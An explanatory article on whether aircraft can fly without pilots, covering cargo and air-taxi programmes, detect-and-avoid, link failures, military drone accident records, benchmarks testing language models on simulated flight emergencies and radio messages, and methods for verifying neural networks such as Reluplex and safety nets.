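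Elroy Air's Chaparral, which takes off vertically and can carry more than 500 pounds of cargo, transported medical supplies, spare parts and cans of water for a week. At Houma-Terrebonne Airport it shared the airspace with other traffic under air traffic control, and its route passed over houses. The flights are useful evidence that controllers can handle such an aircraft, but a week is far too short to show how often it would crash. The programme also exists to gather experience, so taking part in it does not replace a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of a design.

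EHang's aircraft is the strongest precedent for supporters of removing pilots, because the Chinese regulator has approved it to carry passengers who have no controls. It has 16 propellers, and because it flies for only about 20 minutes, it never gets far from a place where it could land. Each short flight also adds little evidence about safety. A hundred thousand ten-minute flights without a fatal accident would amount to fewer than 17,000 hours, which would support an upper bound of one fatal accident in about 5,600 hours.

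No American rival had reached that point by the end of 2025. At a congressional hearing that December, the chairman of the House aviation subcommittee said that nobody yet had a type-certificated electric air taxi, evidently referring to the United States, according to Mondaq. A bill to speed up certification passed a Senate committee in July 2026, but it deals with timetables and paperwork and doesn't define what evidence would show that an aircraft is safe without a pilot. Wisk, which Boeing owns, is the American developer most directly affected, because it has chosen to go straight to flying without a pilot. It had made more than 1,600 test flights with five earlier generations of aircraft before designing its sixth for certification.

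Test flights can make aircraft seem more independent of pilots than they are. Paul (2026), in *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight*, reports that Joby's Caravan taxied, took off, dealt with bad weather and landed without a human pilot, but one pilot was in charge on the ground and another was on board.

### Seeing traffic and understanding the radio

Pilots must look out for other aircraft even when a controller is separating traffic. Detect-and-avoid systems use sensors and software to do this instead. Military Aerospace's *Why can't large drones just fly with regular air traffic?* explains that the software must find the other aircraft, work out whether the two paths conflict, and move out of the way if they do. Transponders are not enough, because some aircraft don't broadcast their position. For example, TCAS would not detect a glider without a transponder.

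The companies have chosen different solutions. Reliable Robotics uses a forward-looking radar that detects aircraft more than eight kilometres away, and fixed rules then determine how the Caravan responds. Its head, Robert Rose, calls this "better than a pilot's eyeballs". Two aircraft approaching head-on at 170 knots each would close eight kilometres in about 46 seconds, or 37 seconds if one were flying at 250 knots. That is long enough for software to turn the aircraft away, but the radar has to detect a small aircraft at that distance and filter out birds and ground clutter. It also cannot detect an aircraft catching up from behind, although the rules of the air make the overtaking pilot responsible for keeping clear.

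Merlin uses cameras with learned components that detect and classify objects. Pyka uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect trees, vehicles, large birds and terrain. Because the lidar's range is short, Pyka plans to add cameras and a learned component, which would be the company's first real use of AI on board. Michael Norcia, Pyka's chief executive, sees no need for AI in most of the work but thinks it is ideal for deciding whether six distant pixels are an aeroplane or a smudge.

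Machine learning is appealing for detecting other aircraft because engineers can write a rule for turning away from an aircraft, but it is much harder to write one that recognises every aircraft in every light. Radar avoids some of this difficulty by measuring distance and speed directly, but it requires extra equipment. If only recognition is learned, fixed rules still control the response, although a correct rule won't help if the camera misses the aircraft.

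The companies differ more over radio. According to Capital FM, Reliable Robotics has a remote pilot talk to controllers and make safety-critical decisions. Merlin wants generative AI, trained on thousands of hours of radio recordings, to understand controllers' instructions and reply. Matt George, its chief executive, admits that this is harder but wants to "move beyond remote piloting". Pyka is happy to let others solve the problem first, and its sprayer mostly avoids it by staying over fields.

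CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a reporter's 2026 flight over Rhode Island in a Caravan fitted with Merlin's system. The software correctly interpreted a mock controller's instruction and replied in a synthetic voice, but the aircraft turned only after the test pilot said "Authorize". Letting the software act without authorisation would be a large step, because a misheard altitude can put an aircraft in another's path. Human pilots reduce this risk by reading instructions back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Software can do the same, but only tests can show how often both the software and the controller would miss a mistake.

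*Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's authorities have completed one stage of certification, a review of how Merlin verifies its software for flight control and automated communication. According to New Atlas' *Autonomous aviation system aims for pilot-free cargo aircraft*, the system would next work as a co-pilot beside a human safety pilot and gather data for later approvals. The US military may use the system before airlines do, since Merlin is now fitting it to the C-130J, a transport aircraft with two pilots.

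These choices bear on the claim that replacing a pilot takes general intelligence. None of the three companies has a certified system that can reason through an unforeseen emergency. Reliable Robotics would leave that to a person on the ground, Pyka operates where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone, and Merlin keeps a pilot on board for now. Stanford's Mykel Kochenderfer told CNN that newer AI-assisted systems are designed to handle more unexpected situations than rule-based automation, but that the technology needs much more hardening. The aircraft in service therefore support the view that narrow automation is enough for narrow jobs. They provide almost no evidence about what an airliner would need over an ocean, because nobody has yet let a machine make the hardest decisions there.

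### When the link fails

Decisions can be made on the ground only while the aircraft can communicate with it. The link can be slow or fail completely. Military Aerospace explains that if the link fails, an aircraft can follow a preprogrammed course, and that the FAA has procedures for controllers to handle such cases. Under a typical lost-link plan, the aircraft holds for a while in case the signal returns, then flies to a chosen airport and lands. Controllers need to know the plan beforehand because they can't get it from the aircraft once the link is lost.

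Reliable Robotics and NASA have agreed to test these situations. AOPA's *Flying the pattern with robot 208B* lists lost links, weak or missing satellite navigation, and detect-and-avoid trials with human observers. Testing these in combination would reveal more than testing any of them alone. An aircraft that has lost its link can still follow its plan, but if satellite navigation has also failed, it needs another way to find the runway.

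The risk from such combinations depends on whether the failures are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the link is unavailable for one hour in 10,000, and that an emergency needing human judgement arises once in 100,000 hours. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in a billion hours, which a regulator might accept. But an electrical fire could cause the emergency and also destroy the radio. If one in 100 of these emergencies also cut the link, the two would coincide about once in ten million hours, a hundred times as often.

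Sharing a supervisor between aircraft creates a similar problem. NBAA reported a few years ago that Zipline's pilots could each monitor up to six delivery drones in the United States and more than 20 in some other countries. This is efficient if problems arise one at a time, but a thunderstorm or a jammer can affect every aircraft in an area, leaving the supervisor the least time for each when they all need help. A drone can land or descend under a parachute, but an aircraft with passengers needs a safer default.

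### What military drone losses show

The armed forces have the longest record of flying large aircraft by remote control, and it is poor by airline standards. In 2014 a Washington Post investigation counted more than 400 major accidents to large American military drones since 2001. The causes included mechanical breakdowns, human error and bad weather. In more than a quarter of the worst crashes, operators had lost their link to the aircraft or had trouble with it. In 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers after losing control of it over Afghanistan.

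The Air Force measures its worst accidents, those that destroy an aircraft, kill someone or cause very costly damage, per 100,000 flight hours. According to the Post, the rate for the MQ-1 Predator was about 14 in its first dozen years and later fell below 5. The larger Reaper had a rate of about 3, or one accident every 33,000 hours. That is roughly 240 times the rate at which large jets are destroyed or written off in Boeing's count, although the military figure also includes accidents that left an aircraft repairable.

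The F-16, which has a pilot on board, had a rate of about 2 over the same recent period, closer to the Reaper's than to an airliner's, so that gap should not be attributed to the missing pilot. Armed forces fly in war zones, accept more risk and often use single-engine aircraft. The Predator was also a cheap design with few backup systems, since losing one would not kill a crew.

Some of the losses are better evidence about remote piloting than about automation. Predator crews landed by hand, using a camera with a narrow field of view and without feeling the aircraft move. Automatic landing would remove that source of error. But these drones rarely had to fly in busy civilian traffic or carry people, so their accident record doesn't cover some of the problems an airliner would face.

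The fall in the Predator's accident rate is probably the more useful comparison. It shows that operators and engineers can make a new kind of aircraft much safer with experience, but the Air Force wrecked dozens of aircraft while gaining that experience. An airline would have to find the same faults before it carried its first passengers.

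## Tests of learning systems and language models as pilots

Researchers have started giving AI systems simulated flight emergencies to see whether they can do more than follow fixed rules. Finding a good action, finding one every time, and finding one in a situation that no manual describes are separate abilities. The argument from general intelligence depends on the third, but almost none of the tests include such a situation.

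### Learning from one pilot

Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley of University College London began publishing results from their Intelligent Autopilot System in 2016. A person flew an aircraft in a simulator while a program recorded the instrument readings and control movements. Baomar and Bentley used the recordings to train several small neural networks to respond to the readings as the person had. Each network had one job, such as working the rudder or the throttle. A single demonstration was often enough to train them. The system later flew simulated airliners from one airport to another and landed in crosswinds beyond the standard autopilot's limits.

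The system also handled engine failures and fires by copying a pilot. But an ordinary program decided which network should act in which condition, so it would not select a suitable network for an emergency it didn't recognise. The crosswind landings are good evidence that a learned component can do a familiar task in harder conditions, but much weaker evidence that it can work out a new one. An autopilot's limits depend partly on what its manufacturer has demonstrated to regulators, so a simulator landing beyond those limits doesn't prove that the standard autopilot would have crashed.

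Many recent tests use general-purpose AI models instead. Developers did not train these models to fly, but did train them on so much text that it probably included flight manuals and accident reports.

### A cockpit made of software

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, tested 12 language models on emergency procedures for two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44. The model sends commands to a cockpit simulated in software, to read an instrument or move a switch, and sees each result before sending the next command. To change conditions such as whether the engine is running or on fire, the model must move the right controls, sometimes in the right order.

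The researchers took 12 kinds of emergency from the manufacturers' handbooks, including engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not come down. They varied the starting conditions to make 73 tasks, and each model attempted every task three times. The model acted as the pilot who monitors the systems, while an imaginary captain flew the aircraft and chose where to land. The model had no checklist, so it had to recall the procedure from its training.

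A run counts as a success only if the aircraft ends up in the state the handbook requires and the model has broken no safety rule. Yuan and colleagues call this safety gating. For example, after an electrical fire, the Cessna handbook says to open the cabin vents only once the fire is out. A model that opens them early fails even if it then closes them. Other rules set a minimum speed for flying on one engine, or require the model to establish a glide speed among its first actions. The tasks contain 259 such rules, and the program doesn't tell the model when it has broken one.

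| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes out of three | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 85.8% |
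| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 81.3% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

Most failures were incomplete procedures, so a failed run doesn't mean a crash. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the outcomes that the researchers considered critical in at least 213 of its 219 runs and broke a safety rule in six. Those six are almost 3 percent of its runs, whereas under the earlier estimate for a single-pilot airliner, the automatic backup could fail only once in 1,000 uses. Yuan and colleagues report no scores for human pilots, so it is unclear how well a crew working from memory would do.

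Rule-based automation would probably do better on these tasks. The researchers kept a task only if a prepared sequence of actions could complete it without breaking a safety rule, so a script for each task would score 100 percent. These scripts have an advantage because each is written for a known emergency. Even so, when a written procedure exists, having a program identify the fault and run the procedure seems safer than having a language model recall it.

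General knowledge of aviation was not enough to handle emergencies reliably. Six of the models also scored between 74 and 89 percent on a test of 1,200 multiple-choice questions, but none of the six succeeded in more than 59 percent of its emergency runs.

Language models may be more useful for looking up a procedure than for reproducing it from memory. Stanford (2026) reports that its researchers and the US Air Force tested an AI system that quickly finds relevant information for pilots in an emergency, first in a simulator and then on a Learjet 25. The pilots still made the decisions. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aim was to help them diagnose problems and reduce their workload.

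### An electrical fire

One DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, on an electrical fire in the Cessna, shows how a mostly correct response can fail. The handbook tells the pilot to first cut the power by turning off the standby battery, the main switches, the avionics and the other electrical loads. The pilot then closes the vents, turns off the cabin heat and air, and uses the fire extinguisher. Once the fire is out, the pilot opens the vents to clear the smoke and restores power.

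The model did everything in the shutdown except turn off the standby battery, which it wrote "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". Because of that omission, the simulated fire kept burning. The model read the warning display five more times, and the fire warning was on each time. It wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the vents and switched the main power and avionics back on, breaking safety rules five times, and ended the run with the warning still showing.

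Pilots sometimes have to disbelieve a warning, as the Qantas 32 crew reportedly did, so engineers can't simply instruct a model to trust every one. But in the ten electrical-fire tasks, a fixed rule that kept the main power off while the fire warning was on would have prevented some of the worst mistakes. Nine of the 12 models failed every run of all ten tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in fewer than half of its runs.

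### The same task three times

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on all three attempts at 53.4 percent of the tasks. If its failures had been spread at random over the tasks, the expected share would have been

$$0.726^3 \approx 0.38.$$

If it had always failed the same tasks, the share would have been 72.6 percent. So some tasks were consistently hard for it, and its results on others varied from run to run.

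Omitted steps explain much of that variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs contained 25 omissions, and for 22 of those omissions the model performed the missing step in another run of the same task. Across the 12 models, the share of omitted steps that the same model performed in another run ranged from 44 to 89 percent. People also forget steps they know well, which is why pilots use checklists.

Running several copies of a model and comparing their actions would probably catch many of these omissions, but it would help less with mistakes that models share. In the failed runs of four models, Yuan and colleagues found several wrong reasons that at least three of the models gave. All four sometimes opened the vents too early in the electrical fire, to clear the smoke. Three closed the cowl flap, which controls the flow of cooling air around the engine, to starve an engine fire of oxygen. The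 Piper's handbook says to open the flap.

GPT-5.6 Sol was not among those four models, but it succeeded in only 40 percent of runs on the kinds of emergency where these ideas were common, compared with 80 percent on comparison tasks. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in conventional software. Language models from different companies may not be very independent either, if they have learned from similar text.

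Consistency also lagged behind ability in a test with drones. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, in which the company Andon Labs tested whether 15 models could make a small drone find and follow a person in an office. The job had five parts, and Andon Labs ran ten simulations of each. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched a reference solution at least once on four parts but on average on only three. Models took six months to go from first reaching that level in a single run to reaching it on average. When Fable 5 controlled the real drone, it flew at a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

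Even a perfect score on AeroCopilotBench would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a model passed all 73 tasks, and the tasks were an independent sample of the emergencies it would face in service. The highest failure rate $p$ compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is given by

$$(1-p)^{73} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.04,$$

or about one emergency in 25. The tasks are also variations on 12 kinds of emergency, so they are not really independent. If each kind counts only once, the bound rises to 22 percent. Repeating the same tasks would measure the model's consistency on them more precisely, but would reveal little about other emergencies.

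### Predicting and controlling motion

In AeroCopilotBench, the captain does the flying. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can predict an aircraft's motion in *PilotBench*. They recorded more than 38 hours of flying near an airport in two types of light aircraft, then divided the data into 708 segments covering nine phases of flight, from the climb after take-off to the final approach. They gave 41 models recent readings, such as height, speed and bank angle, and had them predict the next ones.

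In a closer comparison of nine set-ups, the language models had average errors of 11.3 to 13.6, while a specialised forecasting program had an average error of 7.0. These averages combine feet, knots and degrees, so they are useful only for comparison. The language models did reasonably well in cruise but worse in climb and approach, when height, speed and the aircraft's configuration change together. In those phases their errors rose above 13, while the specialised program's stayed below 8. Prompting the language models to reason about the physics before answering reduced violations of physical and safety limits by about a quarter.

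Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that the models' grasp of physics is brittle. But predicting exact readings may be a poor test of physical reasoning, because a pilot who can fly an approach well would probably struggle to predict them too. An aircraft also doesn't need a language model to predict readings, since specialised software does it better.

*FLY-EVAL++* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that included newer models, found that models with similar average accuracy differed widely in how well they kept errors in speed, height and climb rate within tight limits. On this measure, 21 models scored between about 60 and 93 percent. The researchers call it a safety score, but it measures the size of prediction errors. It does not measure whether a model would make safe decisions, and the data contain no emergencies.

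Language models are also too slow to fly an aircraft directly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that controlling a walking robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, whereas current models produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Even when the researchers paused the simulation between commands so that the delay didn't matter, the models mostly failed at controlling the joints directly. They did much better when they gave instructions to a controller that could already move the robot.

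The same division of work is possible on aircraft. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) describes a simulated drone in which fixed rules maintain stability by issuing commands 30 to 50 times a second, while a model that interprets images takes several seconds to give advice. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports 27 trials in August 2026 in which language models gave commands to real quadcopters. Speed was limited to two metres a second, and a human safety pilot was ready to take over. Twenty-five succeeded, but the researchers call the trials demonstrations and don't calculate a success rate.

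A delay of a few seconds rarely matters when choosing a diversion airport in cruise, but it matters more after a double engine failure at low altitude. GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 13 turns to finish a task in AeroCopilotBench, which would take almost a minute at an assumed four seconds per turn. US Airways 1549 ditched in the Hudson three and a half minutes after hitting geese. The AeroCopilotBench scores don't reflect this delay, because a simulated fire doesn't spread while the model works out its next action.

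### Understanding the controller

A machine that answers air traffic controllers by voice has to recognise their words and work out what they require. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, tested 11 language models on 1,000 real radio messages between pilots and ground controllers at Singapore's Changi Airport. They counted an answer as fully correct only if the model identified the type of message and all its critical details. When a controller tells an aircraft to hold, those details are its callsign and the point where it must stop. Given accurate written transcripts, GPT-5.1 did best, with 42 percent of its answers fully correct. The leading models were good at identifying callsigns, but all the models were weak at identifying runways.

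When speech-recognition software supplied the transcripts, no configuration got any messages fully correct. This result exaggerates the difficulty, because Chang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini on these transcripts, and it scored 16 percent even on accurate ones. They also didn't train any of the language models for the task, and their strict scoring may have penalised some harmless differences in wording.

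Training speech recognition software on local speech helps a great deal. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a simulator for training controllers, reports word error rates of up to 108 percent for off-the-shelf software on Singaporean-accented aviation speech. The rate can exceed 100 percent because words the software adds also count as errors. The simulator's own tuned version reduced this to 23 percent. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites another tuned system with a rate of 15 percent.

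If errors affected each word independently at that rate, a ten-word instruction would come through intact only about 20 percent of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, and many of the words don't matter, so a machine might misunderstand far fewer than the other 80 percent. Reading instructions back would also catch some mistakes. Sending them as text would avoid speech recognition, but GPT-5.1's score on written transcripts suggests that this alone wouldn't be enough. None of these tests included Merlin's system.

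### Emergencies outside the manual

Every task in AeroCopilotBench has a correct answer in a handbook. A model that passes has remembered a procedure and applied it, which Rasmussen would call rule-based behaviour. The scoring penalises departures from the handbook, although a crew facing an unforeseen emergency may have to depart from it. The models' low scores therefore don't show whether they can improvise, and high scores wouldn't either.

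The failures suggest that a model that improvises could reason from general knowledge to an action that sounds sensible but is wrong for the particular aircraft, as happened with the cowl flap. Testers can catch such a mistake by checking the handbook, but that check would not be possible in an emergency the handbook doesn't cover.

Testing improvisation fairly would be difficult. Language models have probably learned about United 232 from accident reports, so a model that steered with engine thrust might be recalling the technique rather than improvising. Researchers would have to invent new failures and give them without warning to human crews, rule-based programs and AI models. They would also need a simulator that responds realistically to actions nobody planned for. The AeroCopilotBench cockpit changes only according to rules its designers wrote, so a solution they hadn't thought of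 would have no effect.

Some evidence on how models handle unfamiliar problems comes from outside aviation. Fortune (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a difficult test of how well a model reasons about situations it has not encountered before. Humans can solve all of its environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that the best model scored about 0.5 percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions.

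This supports the view that present scores are a poor guide to what will soon be possible. Yuan and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, and the models they tested had no checklist. Cummings's 2014 judgement about knowledge-based reasoning is also harder to defend after such rapid progress. But landing a damaged aircraft differs from solving an unfamiliar puzzle because some mistakes are irreversible and the instruments may be wrong.

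More capable models would still need evidence that they are reliable. If a new model passed every task in AeroCopilotBench, its failure rate could still be as high as 4 percent, and lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would take about 40 times as many tasks. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for changed software, testing would have to start again with each new model. Developers could keep testing one version for years, but it would be well behind the newest models by the time they had enough evidence to seek approval.

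## How learned components can be verified

Engineers could not test a small neural network for billions of hours either, but they can restrict it to one job, such as detecting No Entry signs at an airport, and analyse it in ways that are impractical for a large model. In one emergency braking system, a forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a network checks each image for a sign, and an ordinary program warns the crew or brakes if the network detects one in enough images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses this system to work out how well the network has to perform.

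Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. Both steps work for the program that raises the alarm but not for the network. The network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and what the network recognises depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can trace the requirement "detect a No Entry sign" to particular weights. Processing a single image also runs nearly all the code, so a network that recognises nothing can have structural coverage as high as a good one.

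Engineers also can't write the requirement in enough detail. They can say how the alarm should respond to six detections, but not which patterns of pixels make up a worn sign in the rain at dusk. They collect labelled images instead, so a gap in the data can be as dangerous as a missing requirement.

### What replaces tracing

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which means evidence that the data, the training and the trained network are good enough for the job. For the sign detector, a developer would have to:

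- state the operating domain, such as which airports, light, weather and taxiing speeds the system must handle
- show that the training and test images cover that domain
- put a limit on the generalisation error, which is how often the network is wrong about new images
- show that the network is robust, so that a smudge or slight glare doesn't change its answer
- show that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as it did in development.

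Faithful implementation is the closest of these to ordinary engineering. Developers train networks on powerful workstations and often convert the weights to less precise numbers to fit them on smaller computers. This rounding can change the network's output for a borderline image from "sign" to "no sign". Running both versions on the same images should reveal most such differences. The aircraft must also process the camera's signal the same way the developers did for training, or the network will receive images unlike those it was trained on.

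Pai expects regulators to set a failure rate for learned components, though they don't set one for ordinary software. A network frozen after training gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, but which images it receives is partly a matter of chance. If it gets 2 percent of the images it receives in service wrong, its failure rate is 2 percent.

### From a safety target to an error rate

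The distance to the sign limits how many images the network can use. At 30 knots the aircraft needs about 20 metres to brake, and it travels another 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, that leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough time for 12 images. Software that braked without waiting for a pilot would have more than four seconds to collect images.

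The hazard assessment grades a missed alarm as minor because the pilots are also looking for the sign. From the limit for minor failure conditions, Pai derives a target of at most two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The alarm program needs the sign in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability $p$, the chance of no alarm is

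$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

With $p$ at 10 percent, this comes to about five in 100,000, about a quarter of what the target allows. The network could miss 12.4 percent of images and still meet the target.

This surprisingly easy requirement assumes that misses are independent, but low sun or a dirty lens can spoil all 12 images at once. Suppose the network misses every image on one approach in ten and none on the others. It still misses 10 percent of images, but the alarm now fails on 10 percent of approaches, which is 500 times the target.

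Without pilots, nobody else would be looking for the sign, so missing it would be graded as a more severe failure. The limit for a hazardous failure condition is 10,000 times stricter than for a minor one. By the formula, the network could meet a target that much stricter by reducing its misses only from 12.4 percent of images to about 3 percent. An improvement that small can't plausibly make a system 10,000 times safer, which is a good reason to distrust the independence assumption.

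The developer also has to measure the miss rate. Pai uses a standard inequality for the number of test images $\eta$ needed to keep the measured error within $\epsilon$ of the true one, except with probability $\delta$:

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^{2}}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Estimating the error to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9 percent confidence takes 26,393 images. The images must be independent, so 12 frames from one approach would not count as 12 images. They must also represent the conditions in service. If every image came from a dry airport in summer, the formula would give the same answer, but that answer would not be valid in snow.

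### Covering the operating domain

EASA's guidance calls for test data that cover the whole operating domain, but it doesn't explain how to demonstrate that coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes dividing the range of each condition into intervals, listing every combination of intervals, removing the impossible or harmless ones, and counting how many of the rest contain at least one test.

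They applied it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Dividing the height difference into 100 intervals, the aircraft's own climb rate into 32 and the time left into 60 gives 192,000 combinations. Some of these can't lead to a collision. At the highest climb rate considered, an aircraft covers about 530 feet in ten seconds, so another aircraft 1,000 feet above it is no threat if only ten seconds remain. Removing such cases, and those in which the aircraft are already moving apart, leaves 76,416 combinations.

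The researchers had 1.97 million records from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.6 percent. This shows that a huge number of tests can miss most of the domain. It is not a criticism of VerticalCAS, because the researchers had not designed the simulations for coverage. They had simplified the problem by keeping the other aircraft level and ignoring the system's previous advice. Without those simplifications, there would have been 55 million combinations before they removed any.

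A camera has far more combinations of conditions to test. If the sign detector's domain had ten conditions, such as distance, viewing angle, sunlight, rain and dirt on the lens, with ten intervals each, it would have ten billion combinations. Engineers could rule out many of them, but probably not enough to test the rest with real images.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a combination counts as covered after one test, even if the network gave the wrong answer. The list also contains only conditions that somebody thought of. If nobody included obstructions, a sign half hidden by a baggage cart would fall into a combination already marked as covered.

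### Searching for a violation in ACAS Xu

Formal proof can also work for small networks. The best-known example in aviation involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turn instructions to uncrewed aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best instruction for each situation and stored the results in a table of over two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

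*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that searches such networks for violations of a stated property. One property is that "clear of conflict" must never be the best-scoring advice when another aircraft is almost directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast. The program looks for an input within those limits that makes "clear of conflict" score best. Finding one disproves the property and gives the engineers an example to study, while showing that none exists proves the property.

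The difficulty comes from the network's 300 switching units, or ReLUs. Each adds up its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive (on) or zero if it is not (off). For any fixed on-off pattern, the whole network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, handles well. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible patterns, about a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

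Reluplex avoids trying most of them by letting a unit's input and output disagree for a while and then repairing the mismatch. Consider a tiny network that computes

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x),$$

and suppose the question is whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives a $y$ of at least 0.5. The solver starts with everything at zero. Because $y$ is too small, it raises $y$ to 0.5, which requires an output of 0.5 from the first unit. That unit's input is still zero, so the solver raises the input to 0.5, and $x$ has to follow. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero. The solver has found its answer without having to guess whether either unit was on.

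When repairs to one unit keep failing, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often determines whether other units are on or off. After the solver had split on about 10 percent of the units, the rest often needed no splitting.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-approaching aircraft close ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
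| Slower aircraft close ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Distant, much slower aircraft: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | False for 35, proved for 1 |
| Large height difference: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
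| Large height difference after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | False |
| Four other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved |

The researchers decided that the behaviour of the 35 networks was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The property had been too strict. The violation after "weak left" was a real discrepancy from the original table, which simulations had already revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

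The usefulness of a proof depends on the property it proves. At the speeds in the first property, two aircraft at the same height would meet in less than a second, so even good advice would come too late. The proof establishes that the networks are consistent there, but not that they would prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and they acknowledge that this leaves a small gap in the guarantee.

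The same solver can prove robustness around a chosen input. Katz and colleagues tested whether changing any of the numbers in an input by up to 0.1 on the network's scale could alter one network's advice. Of the five inputs they tried, three had no such change that altered the advice, while a change of 0.05 was enough for the other two. Each result holds only near the input tested. Proving robustness for all inputs at once requires analyzing two copies of the network together, which they managed only for small networks.

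### Why cost grows with size

Each extra unit can double the number of on-off patterns, so ten more units can multiply the work by about a thousand. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex is fast in many cases. It took at most 93 seconds on each of eight easy questions, while the best of five other programs solved only three within a four-hour limit. But the 41 proofs in the table's third row took about 110 hours of computing.

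Networks that process images are much larger. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to find the four corners of a runway in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image contains about 150,000 numbers, compared with five inputs for ACAS Xu, and the smallest network they used has over two million switching units in its standard form. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) proposes a version of the method for this kind of network. Even with a faster solver, engineers would still need a mathematical statement of the property to check. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains a runway", whereas "the other aircraft is close and directly ahead" is easy to write as inequalities.

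Proofs about single instructions also don't show that two aircraft will stay apart, because an encounter involves a series of instructions. In a 2022 study cited by Valentin and colleagues, Bak and Tran examined the compressed early prototype of ACAS Xu in closed loop, with each instruction changing the situation for the next, and concluded that it was unsafe.

### A network with a table of its mistakes

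A simpler approach is to find all of a network's mistakes and store the right answers separately. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues tested this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They trained networks to reproduce a table of the right advice at every point on a grid of situations. They then compared the networks with the table at every point and stored the right advice for each point where they disagreed in a smaller table, the safety net. In flight, the program checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed there.

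| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net together | 4.8 megabytes | 223 megabytes |
| Time per answer on a workstation | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The combined system agrees with the full table at every grid point, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a larger safety net. An exhaustive check therefore replaces a statistical estimate of the network's error, and Christensen and colleagues argue that this would satisfy several of EASA's objectives for learned components.

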